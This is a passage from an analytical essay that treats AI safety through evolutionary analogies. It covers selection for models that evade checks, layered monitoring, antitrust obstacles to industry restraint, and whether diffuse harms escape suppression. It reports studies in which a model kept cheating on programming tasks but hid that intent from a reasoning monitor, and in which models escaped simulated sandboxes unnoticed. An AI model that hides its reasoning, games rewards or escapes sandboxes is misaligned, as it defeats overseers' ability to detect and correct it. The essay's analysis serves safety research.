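Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that controls on self-copying AI could favor copies that evade them, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. A developer's training process can have a similar effect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read the written reasoning of another, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing down what it was doing.

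Models can also get better at evasion as a result of becoming more capable, without anyone selecting for it. AISI asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, gives the results for the weakest sandbox. Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

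Boudry replies that developers retrain models that deceive people, but they can do this only when they find the deception.

A safety test removes models that misbehave openly and keeps both those that behave well everywhere and those that behave well only when tested. An antibiotic, by contrast, kills harmless bacteria along with harmful ones and leaves the resistant ones. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate versions, of which ten are well behaved, two behave well only in tests, and 88 misbehave openly. The test removes the 88. Deceptive versions rise from 2% of the total to 17%, but well-behaved versions rise from 10% to 83%, so there are still five well-behaved versions for each deceptive one.

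If the two deceptive versions finish more tasks by cutting corners, and the developer then releases whichever version finishes the most, it may release a deceptive one. The same could happen if respecting limits made a model slower or more annoying to use. Imperfect tests are therefore most likely to favor evasion when good behavior makes a model less useful or less pleasant to use.

Doctors slow the evolution of drug resistance in HIV by giving several drugs at once, because a virus that resists one will usually still be vulnerable to another. Developers can combine checks in the same way. If three checks each miss one case in ten, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only one case in a thousand. But two monitors that read the same written reasoning will both fail if a model stops writing down its plans. A correctly configured sandbox is valuable partly because it doesn't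 depend on anyone guessing what the model intends.

Developers can also keep some checks out of training. If a monitor never affects a model's score, training does not directly reward the model for fooling it. But the developer gives up an easy way to correct the faults the monitor finds and has to look for their cause instead.

### Can a company afford to hold back?

The other objection is that competition will punish any developer that gives up a profitable harm. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how competition can produce futures that almost nobody would have chosen. The historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farming societies tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

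Kelters applies a related argument to AI, claiming that AI systems and the institutions they run follow norms that benefit people, but mostly only as long as they depend on people. As that dependence declines, selection for such norms should weaken, however good alignment techniques become. Kelters concludes that any tolerable future requires limits on AI itself. The premise about dependence has little bearing on today's companies because they still need human customers, but the problem for these companies is that customers may reward the wrong things.

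A company that drops a manipulative feature on its own may lose market share to a rival that keeps it. If a law makes both companies drop it, both may grow more slowly, but neither gains an advantage over the other.

Assadi acknowledges that competition doesn't always eliminate restraint that puts a competitor at a disadvantage. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which probably makes their economies less competitive. Such practices survive partly because technology now changes so quickly that selection has little time to remove them. A careful AI company could survive for the same reason, although selection may take fewer years to remove a company than a country.

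Companies could also agree to hold back together, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

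A lawsuit is only an allegation, but the companies have reason to be careful about agreeing to limit competition, even for safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the defense that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Agreements between competitors can also work against safety. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to conspire to delay it.

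Companies have lawful alternatives to a private agreement. Each can adopt a safety policy on its own, and US law generally protects competitors that jointly ask the government for regulation. If the government imposes the rule, they don't need an agreement among themselves. Officials could also explain in advance which kinds of cooperation they would allow. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance. Guidance would help companies exchange test results or warnings about dangerous behavior. It would help less with an agreement to delay products, which is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

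### Do small harms escape suppression?

In Scott and West's model, suppressors eliminate strong drivers but not weak ones. If the same holds for AI, developers, courts and regulators will suppress large, visible harms, while small harms spread over many people will last. Nobody has tested this hypothesis systematically.

In several cases, developers and legislators have acted against conspicuous harms but left subtler ones in place. OpenAI withdrew a conspicuously flattering version of GPT-4o, but milder flattery remains common in chatbots. The state chatbot laws concentrate on suicide. An early version of California's bill would also have restricted chatbots that reward users at unpredictable intervals to encourage more use, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. Companion app makers have changed their rules for minors after deaths, while companies whose apps keep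 adults chatting for an extra minute by hinting at one more thing have had much less to fear.

The cost of suing explains part of this. A misleading subscription screen that costs a million users $20 each does $20 million of damage. But none of those users will pay a lawyer thousands of dollars to recover $20, whereas a family that has lost a child will sue.

In animals, the genes that could disable a driver are inside the host and lose in proportion to the host's loss, but people who want to suppress a diffuse harm have to find each other first. Class actions bring them together, and so do attorneys general. Under FTC policy, a small harm to many people can count as a substantial injury. Many companies' terms of service make customers give up the right to join a class action, which makes diffuse harms harder to suppress.

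Other cases count against the hypothesis. The school bans respond to a harm that is gradual, hard to trace and still uncertain, yet the two largest districts in the United States acted on it. Governments eventually removed lead from petrol, although the damage to any one child was usually invisible. Tobacco and coal remain on sale, although tobacco and coal smoke each kill millions of people. Lead, tobacco and coal suggest that the size of a harm matters less than whether someone with the power to stop it can see it and would gain by stopping it.

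The known cases are also a biased sample, because deaths and security breaches make the news, and so do the responses to them. If a company quietly removed a mildly manipulative feature because an employee disliked it, nobody outside the company would know.

A fair test would have to begin before the outcomes are known. Researchers could list several dozen suspected harms from AI products, estimate how badly each one hurts a typical victim and how easily the victim could trace its cause, and then record how long each takes to decline. If harms that are equally easy to trace decline at the same rate whatever their size, the analogy with suppressor genes is wrong about the importance of size. If small harms last longer even when users know exactly what caused them, the analogy is at least partly right.
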